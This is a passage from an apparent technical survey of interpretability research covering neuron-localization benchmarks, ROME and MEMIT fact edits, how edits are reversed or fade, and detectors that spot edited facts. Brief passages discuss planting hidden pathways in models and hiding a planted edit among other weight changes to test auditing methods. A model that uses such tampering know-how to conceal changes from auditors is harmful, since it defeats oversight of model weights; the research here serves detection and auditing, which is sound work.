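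The remaining disagreement is about interpretation, because the MLP could contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel, like the two diagonal directions in the first table. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility, and that rotating the toy network's coordinates would make the "illusory" direction look like the natural one. They consider cancellation unlikely in real models, partly because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. Random weights can't have learned anything about names, so finding such a direction is weak evidence that an MLP processes names.

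Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) offer a way to settle part of the dispute in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They found that common interventions often produce activations unlike those of normal runs, and argue that whether this is a problem depends on the claim being made. By that standard, the MLP patch is good evidence of what the layer can be made to do, but poor evidence of what it normally does.

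### Controls for a localization claim

An edit-based claim about where something is stored first needs a comparison with random locations, using the best edit at each one. Using the best edit matters because the selected heads looked special in Wang and Veitch's first comparison, which steered with ready-made vectors. For ROME, Hase and colleagues already provided much of this control by editing GPT-J at nine layers, and the edits worked at almost all of them.

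When a method learns which part of an activation to change, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend also patching the whole activation at the same place as a reference, because copying it involves no training. A larger effect from the learned change is not stronger evidence for a location. On a movie review task, a direction that DAS learned in the final state of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the output three times as far as copying the whole state did. Across 14 models, most of this kind of excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input instead of rewarding ever larger effects.

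Neither comparison shows that the behavior depends on the component. A necessity test disables the component and checks whether the behavior disappears, preferably alongside the same test on random components of equal size. Wang and Veitch point out that anyone who wants to monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads needs at least this evidence, because otherwise the behavior could change without those heads changing. A negative result is harder to interpret, because another component may hold the same information or a normally inactive backup may take over.

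Researchers also need to check that the model uses the pathway in normal operation. For a weight edit, they need to check the unedited model, because the edit makes the new pathway part of the edited model's normal operation. For interventions on activations, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a test with known answers by planting pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions had relied on them. In a task that required choosing "he" or "she", between 81 and 100 percent of DAS's successes came mainly through planted pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their usual range.

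Their check keeps each later MLP neuron within the range of values it takes in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. It detected 80 to 94 percent of the successes that depended on such pathways. When every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination of values was unusual, it detected at most 2.6 percent.

In the unmodified models, the check flagged at most 0.8 percent of successes from standard interventions. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that normally carried the signal, the check flagged about 30 percent of successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B. The low rate for standard interventions is reassuring about patches to the residual stream, where Liu and Chen intervened. It is weaker evidence about the hidden activations of MLPs, where Makelov and colleagues found their spurious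 directions and where ROME reads its keys.

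## Can localization methods find a location chosen in advance?

Hase and colleagues could not tell whether causal tracing had identified the wrong layers, because nobody knew where GPT-J stored the facts they edited. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) avoided this problem by training new information into randomly chosen neurons and then checking whether five localization methods could find those neurons.

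### The INJ benchmark

This test, called INJ (for "injection"), uses 156 sentences that define things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models were trained only on text released before 2021, so they couldn't already have memorized the sentences.

For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of the model and drew 1 percent or 0.1 percent of its MLP neurons at random from all layers. They trained only those neurons' columns in the MLP's second matrix, using ordinary gradient descent, until the average loss per token was below 0.05 (a probability of about 95 percent for each token). Because no other weights changed, the answer key is the list of drawn neurons.

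A localization method receives the trained model and the sentence, and names a fixed percentage of the neurons in every layer. Its score is recall, the share of the drawn neurons that it named:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\Gamma \cap \hat{\Gamma}|}{|\Gamma|}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the set of drawn neurons and $\hat{\Gamma}$ is the set the localization method returns. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400), so a draw of 0.1 percent selects about 307. A method that finds 146 of these has a recall of 48 percent. A random 0.1 percent of all neurons would include, on average, 0.1 percent of the drawn ones.

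The fixed quota per layer limits recall, because the random draw takes more neurons from some layers than from others. By a rough calculation, a method that can select only six neurons in each layer of GPT-2 XL would reach about 80 percent recall even with a perfect ranking. But the quota also helps the methods, because they tend to give their highest scores to neurons in the bottom layers. When Chang and colleagues used Hard Concrete, one of the five methods, to rank all the neurons of Pythia-6.9B together, its recall fell from 46 to 29 percent.

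### Five ways to score a neuron

*Activations* multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of the vector it writes, so it gives higher scores to neurons that write a lot while the model processes the sentence. *Integrated gradients* (IG) scales a layer's activations from zero to their actual values and adds up each neuron's effect on the probability of the correct token along the way. *Zero-Out* switches off one neuron at a time and measures how much the loss on the sentence rises.

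The other two methods come from network pruning, which shrinks models by removing unneeded parts. *Slimming* learns a multiplier between 0 and 1 for every neuron at once, keeping the loss on the sentence low while a penalty pushes the multipliers toward zero. It then selects the neurons with the largest multipliers. *Hard Concrete* works the same way but pushes each multiplier to almost exactly 0 or 1.

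Localizing one memorized text in Pythia-6.9B took 0.3 seconds with Activations, 12 seconds with Slimming, a minute with Hard Concrete, 43 minutes with IG and eight and a half hours with Zero-Out. The study has no Zero-Out results for that model because the method took so long.

### How much they found

In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of drawn neurons that a method found when it returned as many neurons as the researchers had drawn. The second is the percentage it found when it returned five times as many.

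| Model | Neurons drawn | Hard Concrete | Slimming | Zero-Out | IG | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 1% | 49.5 / 87.4 | 48.1 / 80.7 | 24.9 / 53.8 | 20.5 / 49.9 | 3.0 / 13.3 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1% | 29.7 / 48.1 | 19.3 / 41.1 | 4.1 / 13.7 | 4.3 / 13.3 | 2.1 / 12.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1% | 34.3 / 72.1 | 37.0 / 61.5 | 10.6 / 21.4 | 11.6 / 23.9 | 7.8 / 30.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1% | 36.8 / 76.4 | 39.9 / 66.5 | – | 12.8 / 27.2 | 7.9 / 27.3 |
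| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.1% | 56.4 / 93.7 | 58.9 / 94.4 | 54.1 / 90.9 | 53.5 / 84.8 | 11.1 / 51.5 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.1% | 47.5 / 68.0 | 35.4 / 69.5 | 14.3 / 31.9 | 13.8 / 29.7 | 7.5 / 30.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.1% | 48.5 / 86.7 | 48.3 / 73.9 | 16.5 / 26.6 | 18.0 / 30.2 | 21.6 / 52.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.1% | 46.4 / 82.3 | 48.5 / 71.0 | – | 29.3 / 39.6 | 34.0 / 59.5 |

Every method did better than chance, and the two pruning methods usually did much better than the others. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because the pruning methods consider many neurons together, while the others score each neuron separately.

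The second numbers make the methods look more accurate than they are. Hard Concrete found 82.3 percent of the drawn neurons in Pythia-6.9B, but it named five times as many neurons as were drawn, so only about one in six of the neurons it named was correct.

Recall was higher when the researchers trained fewer neurons, even though the target was ten times smaller. They suggest that the information was more concentrated and therefore easier to find. But the Activations score depends partly on the length of the vector a neuron writes, and storing a whole sentence in a few hundred vectors may make them unusually long. If so, the method could find those neurons without tracing how the model recalls the sentence, which is a reason to be careful with the scores.

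The answer key lists every neuron that the researchers trained, but some of these may contribute nothing to recalling the sentence, so a method that correctly left them out would score lower on recall. The random draw does prevent a method from scoring well by always picking the same popular layer. This matters for causal tracing, but tracing wasn't among the five methods tested, so INJ doesn't show whether it can find a known location.

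### Removing text the model memorized in training

The second test, DEL (for "deletion"), uses text that models had memorized during ordinary training. Chang and colleagues collected 505 such passages for each Pythia model by giving it 32 tokens of its training text and checking whether it continued almost word for word for another 48. For GPT-2 XL, whose training data isn't public, they searched by hand and found 105 passages, including poems, famous quotations, the MIT software license and the signs of the zodiac.

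Nobody knows which neurons hold these passages, so the test removes the neurons that a method selects and measures how much worse the model predicts the passages. The table shows the results of zeroing 0.5 percent of the neurons in every layer except the bottom one. The first number is the drop in the percentage of tokens predicted correctly in the target passage, and the second is the average drop for the other memorized passages.

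| Model | Hard Concrete | Slimming | Zero-Out | IG | Activations | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 57.1 / 4.8 | 57.8 / 6.4 | 46.1 / 4.8 | 40.8 / 3.4 | 29.5 / 4.7 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 53.2 / 10.5 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 25.9 / 2.5 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 57.7 / 14.7 | 48.7 / 11.3 | – | 32.3 / 4.9 | 26.8 / 8.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

Hard Concrete erased more than half of the target passage in all three models, but in Pythia-6.9B it also did the most damage to the other passages. Part of that damage comes from erasing more. When Hard Concrete removed 0.1 percent of the neurons, Pythia-6.9B's score fell by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on the other passages, similar to the drops when IG removed five times as many.

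The damage often fell on related text. Removing the neurons for one mailing address hurt the model's recall of others, and the methods could not separate the order of the zodiac signs from the order of the planets. Either the methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages, in which case no method could separate them. DEL can't show which is true because the correct neurons aren't known, and INJ can't because each of its models holds only one planted sentence.

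### Does the agreement make planted locations realistic?

Chang and colleagues report that the two benchmarks rank the methods consistently, with Hard Concrete slightly ahead of Slimming, then Zero-Out and IG, and Activations last. Methods that were better at finding planted neurons were also better at finding neurons that mattered for naturally memorized text, which is some evidence that success on planted locations is not an artifact of planting.

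The results on the two benchmarks agree less closely than that order suggests. In both Pythia models, Activations found more of the planted neurons than IG when the researchers had trained 0.1 percent of neurons, but it erased less of the target than IG on DEL. Slimming also beat Hard Concrete in several of the INJ tests. Both benchmarks consistently support only the broader finding that pruning methods beat the rest, which is a comparison between two groups made up of just five methods.

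The agreement is also only about how the methods rank, so a recall of 48 percent on planted neurons doesn't mean that a method finds 48 percent of the neurons behind a naturally memorized poem. The pruning methods may have an advantage on DEL that is unrelated to location, because they learn which neurons a model can do without on a given text, and DEL scores them by removing neurons.

Scores based on removal can mislead. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared equal-sized *circuits*, subsets of a model's components that are supposed to explain a behavior. The usual score measures whether the model's output stays the same when the signals from everything outside the circuit are replaced. Some of the circuits came from small models whose mechanisms are known because researchers built them in. On one such model, when the outside signals were replaced with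 zeros, the circuit that reproduced the model's behavior less well got the better score in 71.7 percent of comparisons between the known mechanism and an altered version. Using signals from other prompts instead of zeros reduced this to 1.1 percent.

DEL also sets activations to zero, but for at most 0.5 percent of the neurons per layer, so it should disturb the rest of the model much less. INJ is still the better test of location because its score doesn't depend on how damage affects the model.

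### How INJ differs from a ROME edit

INJ uses gradient descent to change randomly chosen neurons across all layers, training only on the planted sentence. A ROME edit changes one matrix, using a formula that also limits the effect on ordinary keys. INJ tests whether a model can repeat a text word for word, while a ROME edit should also work on paraphrases.

The recall measure doesn't carry over to ROME. Under ROME's formula, the column that belongs to neuron $i$ changes by

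$$\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)_i$$

so almost every one of the 6,400 neurons in GPT-2 XL's layer 18 changes, all in the same direction but by different amounts. The answer key would then contain 6,400 neurons in one layer and none elsewhere. A method that named six neurons per layer could reach a recall of only 0.1 percent, even if it picked the six that changed most. For a ROME edit it would make more sense to check whether the method ranks layer 18 first, and how closely the input direction it finds matches $C^{-1}k_*$.

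INJ may be closer to natural memory in one respect. When Chang and colleagues removed the same number of neurons from a single layer of GPT-2 XL instead of spreading them over 47 layers, the model forgot much less of the target passage, except in the bottom layers, where removal damaged all the memorized text. They conclude that memorized text is spread over many layers, which makes a one-layer edit an unusually compact target. However, they tested verbatim text, and facts may be stored differently.

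### Other benchmarks with an answer key

No published benchmark appears to score localization methods by their recall of ROME or MEMIT edits. The closest work is *Circuit-Diff*, which makes a MEMIT edit and compares the model's active interpretable features before and after. In the Eiffel Tower example, a band of new features appeared in layers 7 to 10 at the last token of the tower's name, which is consistent with the edit to layers 3 to 10. However, the paper uses the edit to discover features related to a fact and does not grade the method on finding the edited layers. Youssef and colleagues recover the content of ROME edits from the weights, which is a separate task from locating them.

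*LACUNA* (2026), a newer testbed for unlearning (trying to make a model forget something), records which individual parameters hold the injected knowledge. *LACUNA* criticizes an earlier benchmark, apparently INJ, for training the chosen weights without also preserving general language ability, and for working with whole neurons instead of single parameters. The first criticism matters more for testing localization, since a planted change that also disturbs unrelated text may be easier to notice.

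When researchers don't know the true location, they have to judge localization methods indirectly. *KLoB* (2023) checks whether a method's results have properties expected of a reliable method, such as consistency. That can expose a bad method, but a consistent method could still point to the wrong place. Successful unlearning doesn't show that a method found the right place either. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions of a model worked as well as changing the regions that localization had identified.

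### Separating the source from the carriers

A method can also miss a known location by finding a place that only passes the information on. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to separate the weights where a behavior originates from the components that carry it. Their method needs two models with the same architecture, one of which shows the behavior more strongly. It copies the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron from the stronger model into the weaker one and measures how much of the behavior's internal signal appears.

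They applied it to instruction following in three pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks were six simple instructions, such as writing without commas or only in capital letters. To measure the signal, they computed a steering direction at one middle-to-late layer from the tuned model's activations with and without the instruction. If $F$ is the similarity between a model's activation and this direction, the effect of component $c$ is

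$$E(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ from tuned}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

averaged over inputs. Suppose the similarity is 0.2 in the base model and 0.8 in the tuned one, and copying one neuron raises it to 0.35. That neuron's effect is 0.15/0.6, or 25 percent.

Sun and colleagues also copied activations to compare the results with those from copying weights. On the capital-letters task in the 3B model, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching picked out MLP neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of those heads badly damaged the behavior, but restoring them in the base model brought back much less of it than restoring the early neurons did. Sun and colleagues therefore describe the neurons as candidate sources and the heads as places that collect and route the signal.

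They also traced backward from the 20 highest-ranked heads to the neurons that supplied them. Depending on the model, weight patching had found an average of 34 to 37 percent of these neurons across tasks and heads. The two results are consistent, but they aren't independent confirmation because both rely on the same internal direction. In another test, copying the top 5 percent of components into the base models restored more instruction following when weight patching had chosen them. This is unsurprising because weight patching also selects components by copying weights.

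Speed is another limitation. Testing every neuron of the 13B model exactly took about 20 days of computing time, so the researchers mostly used a gradient approximation that takes under 30 seconds. The top 1,000 neurons from the two methods overlapped by 80 percent in the 3B model but only 49 percent in the 13B model.

None of these experiments had a known source to check against. INJ models could supply one, although subtracting the original weights would also reveal which neurons the researchers trained. Weight patching could add an estimate of how much each trained neuron contributes, which the INJ answer key lacks. A harder test would plant a behavior in known neurons and then fine-tune the whole model on unrelated text, so that nearly all the weights differ and subtraction no longer identifies those neurons.

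## What changes inside a model after an edit

Researchers already know which weights a ROME edit changed, so they don't need weight patching to find the source of the new answer. They can trace how that answer reaches the edited model's output and what happens to the old one.

### One mask that reverses many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, asked whether edits of different facts depend on the same weights. They trained a binary mask $K$ the same size as the edited matrix $\hat{W}$ and multiplied the two entry by entry. A one in the mask keeps the edited weight, and a zero sets the weight to zero rather than restoring its value from before the edit.

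A single mask had to work for thousands of edits. Each training example used its own edited matrix, which stayed fixed while the mask changed. The training loss combines three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \max(0,\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} - 0.10) + \max(0,\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{restoration}} + 3)$$

The first measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the original model's. The second penalizes the mask for deleting more than 10 percent of the weights. In the third,

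$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{restoration}} = -[\log P(o \mid x) - \log P(o^* \mid x)]$$

so the penalty disappears once the original object $o$ is about 20 times ($e^3$) as probable as the edited object $o^*$.

For ROME, Holmov and colleagues trained on 3,000 separate CounterFact edits and tested on 1,700 others with the same ten relations. For MEMIT, they trained on one batch of 1,000 edits, tested on another, and masked only the last edited layer. The last column of the table gives the perplexity of the original, edited and masked models, a measure of how poorly each predicts ordinary text.

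| Method | Model | Weights deleted | Original object preferred, training edits | Original object preferred, unseen edits | Original top word restored, unseen edits | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% | 17.8 / 44.5 / 25.7 |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% | 9.5 / 9.6 / 10.1 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% | 7.4 / 8.1 / 7.8 |
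| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% | 17.8 / 17.9 / 19.0 |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% | 9.5 / 10.8 / 12.5 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% | 7.4 / 7.7 / 7.7 |

The unseen edits matter most, because the mask cannot contain answers about subjects that were not used to make it. The mask also worked on 1,000 ROME edits with ten new relations, restoring the original object in 77 percent of cases in GPT-2 XL and 59 percent in LLaMA-3.2.

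A score of 82 percent may be close to a complete reversal, because even unedited models prefer the false object for some CounterFact facts. Checking whether the original model's top word returns is a stricter test, although that word can be something like "the" rather than an answer.

The mask does more than remove the edit. Only 18 percent of the weights it deleted in GPT-2 XL were ones ROME had changed strongly. Deleting the most strongly changed weights instead could also reverse over 90 percent of edits, but this required deleting 30 percent of the matrix. Setting a weight to zero also removes whatever it did before the edit, so the mask may partly offset the edit's output instead of removing its cause. For MEMIT, masking only one of the five edited layers in GPT-2 XL was enough to reverse most edits.

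### The route from the edited layer to the answer

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, followed individual edits through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They found the circuit for a fact by cutting connections between components one at a time and keeping those whose removal made the answer less probable. One ROME edit made the model name Intel as the creator of the Platform Controller Hub. Before the edit, an attention head in layer 15 attended to "controller" and wrote "controller" at the end of the prompt. After the edit, the same head wrote "Intel", although its own weights had not changed.

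Yao and colleagues also edited layers 6, 12 and 18 in turn. After a ROME edit, the new answer peaked a few layers past the edited one, whereas after fine-tuning a single MLP it rose sharply at the edited layer. A logit lens would therefore point to the right layer for the fine-tuned model and to a later one for the ROME edit, because the ROME edit's information still has to pass from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. The evidence comes from a small number of examples, and Yao and colleagues caution that the logit lens is less reliable in early layers.

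Holmov and colleagues examined 1,000 edits in each of two models. They used the logit lens to split the answer's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, into contributions from each MLP and attention layer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP contributed 4.55, compared with a baseline of 0.13, and attention contributions rose sharply in the layers that followed. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer's contribution rose modestly, and attention contributions rose much later, at layers 19 to 21. The MLPs after the edited layer behaved broadly the same for original and edited facts. When they applied the mask, the extra attention contributions disappeared.

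Their explanation is that the edit writes an amplified signal, later attention layers attend to it too strongly, and the old fact is suppressed but not erased. They call this "overattention". However, they measured what the attention layers write, not how strongly those layers attend to each token. A head that attends to "Tower" exactly as before will write more about Rome if the state at "Tower" now contains more about Rome. The mask result can't distinguish these possibilities either, since weakening the signal at its source would reduce the later contributions in both cases.

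Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025, *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*) measured attention in GPT-J after ROME edits, using questions for which the edited object is the wrong answer. Some questions asked something else about the edited subject, and others asked about a different subject after a sentence stating the edit. On the first kind, the right answer was more probable than the edited object in 80 percent of cases before the edit and 12 percent after it. The probability of the wrong answer correlated with the increase in the most affected heads' attention to the subject's last token (0.53 and 0.55 on the two kinds of question). Copying the original model's attention weights into ten layers of the edited model lowered the edited object's probability by 54 percent on one kind and 90 percent on the other. So attention shifts toward the edited subject, and the shift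 causes much of the error on these questions. But the edit should not have changed these answers, so the results don't show that it needs the shift to work on its own prompt.

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, calculated how each component of GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B affected the probabilities of the old and new answers. They agree with Holmov and colleagues that middle and late attention layers promote the new answer most. But they found that attention and MLPs together pushed the old answer down in the middle layers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the MLPs still process it as before. They saw a similar pattern when they put the new fact in the prompt without changing any weights, so strong attention contributions to a new answer are not a distinctive sign of a weight edit.

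### Does an edit need this mechanism?

Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask active while making new edits with ROME, and the success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. They conclude that the mechanism is necessary for edits to succeed. But more than a third of the edits still worked, and they describe no comparison with a random mask of the same size.

ROME's formula also assumes that it can use every weight in the matrix. In the earlier two-dimensional example, ROME maps the key $(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$ with the matrix on the left:

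$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 1.6 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If a mask deletes the upper right entry, the left matrix returns $(1.4, 1)$ instead of the target $(3, 1)$. The right matrix has a zero in that entry, so it returns exactly $(3, 1)$ under the same mask.

The same holds in a real model. The target value sets one condition for each output dimension, and even in the most heavily masked dimension of GPT-2 XL, about a quarter of the 6,400 weights are unmasked. An edit that changed only the unmasked weights could still give the key exactly ROME's target value, though it might disturb other keys more. The drop to 38 percent therefore shows that ROME's usual solution relies on the masked weights, but not that every successful edit must. It also provides little evidence about attention, because the mask acts on an MLP.

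Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether edits depend on overattention. During editing, they added a penalty that kept the heads with the largest shifts close to their original attention patterns. Across five models and five editing methods, the penalty greatly reduced spillover to other questions but lowered edit success by only 0.19 percent. If overattention were the main reason edits work, restricting it should have lowered success more. Overattention therefore looks more like a side effect of editing than a requirement for it, although the penalty covered only some heads and others may have compensated.

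### Overconfident answers

In Holmov and colleagues' comparison, unedited GPT-2 XL gave the original objects an average probability of 0.045. The edited objects averaged 0.87 after ROME edits and 0.61 after MEMIT edits. Part of this gap reflects facts the model had barely learned, since known facts averaged 0.27 before editing. In LLaMA-3.2, the average probability rose from about 0.00002 before editing to only 0.0002 afterward. This is a roughly tenfold increase, but such small probabilities are poor evidence of a dominant answer.

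The overconfidence extends to questions that require a further step. For example, after an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, a question might ask which college the founder of Microsoft attended. On such questions, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-J gave the edited object (here, "Steve Jobs") an average probability of 0.3 percent before editing, 41 percent after a ROME edit and 26 percent after a MEMIT edit. Yao and colleagues saw the same problem inside GPT-2 medium. After they changed a designer's home country from France to China, the model answered "China" when asked for the currency of the designer's home country, and the attention head that had previously extracted the currency now extracted "China".

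Holmov and colleagues argue that edits fail to carry over to related facts because they only suppress the old knowledge. The results from Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the edited model is overconfident in the edited object. ROME raised the average probability of the correct answer to these two-step questions from 5 to 18 percent, so the new fact did carry over to some of the reasoning, but the edited object was usually more probable. When Zhang and colleagues changed the editing objective so that the model processed the new fact more like a fact stated in the prompt, the edited object's probability fell from 41 to 11 percent, while the correct answer's stayed about the same, at 17 percent. Much of the overconfidence therefore comes from how ROME chooses its value vector.

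### Suppressed or overwritten?

The model still contains whatever the unedited matrices contributed to the old answer. Tests are needed to determine whether the edited model can still produce that answer.

The mask results show that an edited model can often still produce the old answer, at least after some weights are deleted. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered old answers without changing any weights. They used 1,000 edited facts to train a prefix of 16 vectors that goes before the prompt, then tested it on 1,000 others. Across three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the original model's top word returned for 80 percent of the unseen edits. With a prefix of ordinary text tokens, it returned for 49 percent.

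Baser and colleagues also trained prefixes for *unedited* models, and average factual recall rose by 54 percent relative to ordinary prompting, so the benefit is not specific to edited models. The prefix may work by favoring factual recall in general, enough to outweigh the edit. Even if so, a single prefix shared across facts can't contain the answers to ones it wasn't trained on, so the edited model must still hold much of the information.

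Ordinary text in the prompt can bring back an edited model's original answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this "superficial editing". In their example, an edited model names Donald Trump as the US president but returns to Joe Biden when the prompt begins by asking whether Biden is the president. They tested three kinds of added text: a question like that one, the original answer repeated, and a Wikipedia summary about it. In Llama 3 8B, the summary brought back the original answer in 55 percent of cases after ROME edits and 73 percent after AlphaEdit edits. The question did so in 38 percent of cases after ROME edits and 35 percent after AlphaEdit edits.

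Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases that had already shown the problem, so these rates don't estimate how often edits fail in general. Every kind of added text also names the original object, so the model could be copying it from the prompt. Xie and colleagues traced the effect to certain attention heads in late layers. Switching these heads off lowered the old answer's average probability from 57 to 36 percent after ROME edits of Llama 3 8B, but raised the new answer's only from 16 to 21 percent. Heads that copy from the prompt could also produce this result, so it is weaker evidence for stored knowledge than the mask or the prefix.

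Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, infer the opposite, that ROME had erased the true answer. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL say that Apple developed Windows Mobile, then fine-tuned the model on unrelated web text. "Apple" started at 99 percent probability and dropped out of the top three words, but "Microsoft" did not replace it. After two epochs (passes through the training text), the leading answers were Intel, Nokia and Google. The true answer also stayed improbable on average over 50 edits.

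That inference is too strong, because fine-tuning may weaken the part of the edit that promotes "Apple" while leaving enough of the disturbance to suppress "Microsoft". Testing a model in this state with a mask or a recovery prefix would be a better test of erasure, but nobody appears to have tried it. For now, the evidence favors suppression for most edits, though the old answer does not necessarily return when an edit stops working.

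### Edits fade during fine-tuning

Wen and Zhang also compared edited facts with facts the model had learned in training. The edited answers started with probabilities above 99 percent, compared with about 60 percent for the learned ones, yet the model lost more of the edited facts after most kinds of fine-tuning. A high probability on the editing prompt therefore does not reliably predict whether a fact will survive fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang removed training text containing the main words of the facts, so direct contradiction is unlikely to explain the losses. Fine-tuning a five-layer window did the most damage when the window was centered on the edited layer. When they fine-tuned only the layers after layer 40, edited facts survived as well as learned ones.

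Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested how well edits survive fine-tuning across 254 combinations of models, editing methods and training settings. The results varied widely. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits of Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, reduced the edits' success rate from 93 to 50 percent. After 1,000 MEMIT edits of GPT-J, full fine-tuning reduced it only from 99.1 to 98.7 percent. AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because AlphaEdit writes into directions that are barely active on ordinary text, so fine-tuning can change them without raising the training loss.

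They also fine-tuned parts of a Llama 2 model that contained 1,000 AlphaEdit edits. Training only the edited layers lowered the edits' success rate from 100 to 58 percent, and training only the other layers lowered it to 60 percent. Before editing, the model preferred the new object about 20 percent of the time. Fine-tuning can therefore stop an edit from working without changing the edited weights.

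Cheng and colleagues add that training all layers together removed fewer edits, leaving 91 percent intact. That comparison looks unreliable, because the all-layer figures they give for 100 and 1,000 edits (98.00 and 90.55 percent) are identical to their results for GPT-2 XL with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. Their main results for Llama 2 with DoRA are 61.00 and 56.90 percent. If those figures are correct, training all layers removed at least as many edits as training some of them.

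### Which location should a test score?

A MEMIT edit of GPT-2 XL changes layers 13 to 17, but Holmov and colleagues found the largest increase in attention contributions at layers 25 to 35. A localization method that identifies layer 30 may therefore have found where the new answer is carried to the output, not where the weights changed. Checking this requires intervening on the edited model, for example by copying attention weights as Wang and colleagues did.

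Fine-tuning a model to hide a planted edit among many other weight changes may also disable the edit. A method that examines the model's behavior would then be correct to find nothing. Researchers should check that the model still gives the edited answer before scoring such a method, and check again after any later training, even if the edited layers were frozen.

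## Detecting an edited fact from activations and outputs

Edited models are usually overconfident in their new answers, so an examiner can look for edits by running the model, without examining its weights. The examiner gives the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and uses its activations or output probabilities to decide whether the answer comes from training or from an edit. The examiner checks one fact at a time, rather than classifying the whole model as in Messenger's test for a removed refusal direction.

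### The first detectors

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) introduced the task of detecting edited facts. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN. MEND and MALMEN train a second network to turn a requested fact into a weight change. For each combination of model, method and dataset (ZSRE or CounterFact), they made 1,000 edits. They kept an edit only if the new object was the model's top answer to a paraphrase of the editing prompt, which left 127 to 878 edits per combination. The detectors also saw only paraphrases, since a real examiner wouldn't know the original prompt.

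Each detector was an AdaBoost classifier, which combines many simple decision trees. Its input was the last layer's activation at the end of the prompt (the hidden state), the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities, or both. The researchers trained it on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts and tested it on other facts, half of them edited. The table shows F1 scores as percentages, first for ZSRE and then for CounterFact. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged facts that were edited) and recall (the share of edited facts that the detector flagged).

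| Model | Editor | Hidden states | Probabilities | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ROME | 96.8 / 86.0 | 96.4 / 89.2 | 98.0 / 90.7 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 80.2 / 65.3 | 86.7 / 75.6 | 88.7 / 77.9 |
| GPT-J | MEND | 60.4 / 59.4 | 81.9 / 76.5 | 81.4 / 59.4 |
| GPT-J | MALMEN | 49.7 / 57.1 | 74.0 / 65.2 | 76.0 / 62.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 96.1 / 91.7 | 92.3 / 89.4 | 96.6 / 92.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 69.9 / 68.0 | 67.5 / 76.2 | 74.2 / 74.5 |
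| GPT-2 XL | MEND | 57.8 / 52.5 | 75.7 / 73.0 | 72.5 / 53.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | MALMEN | 48.5 / 62.6 | 68.0 / 65.6 | 70.4 / 67.7 |

A detector that called every fact edited would have a precision of 50 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of 67. Detectors that used only hidden states did no better than this on MEND and MALMEN edits. ROME edits were easy to detect with any of the features. MEMIT edits were harder to detect, but each MEMIT model held all 1,000 edits at once, while the researchers made ROME edits one at a time, so the editing method may not explain the whole difference.

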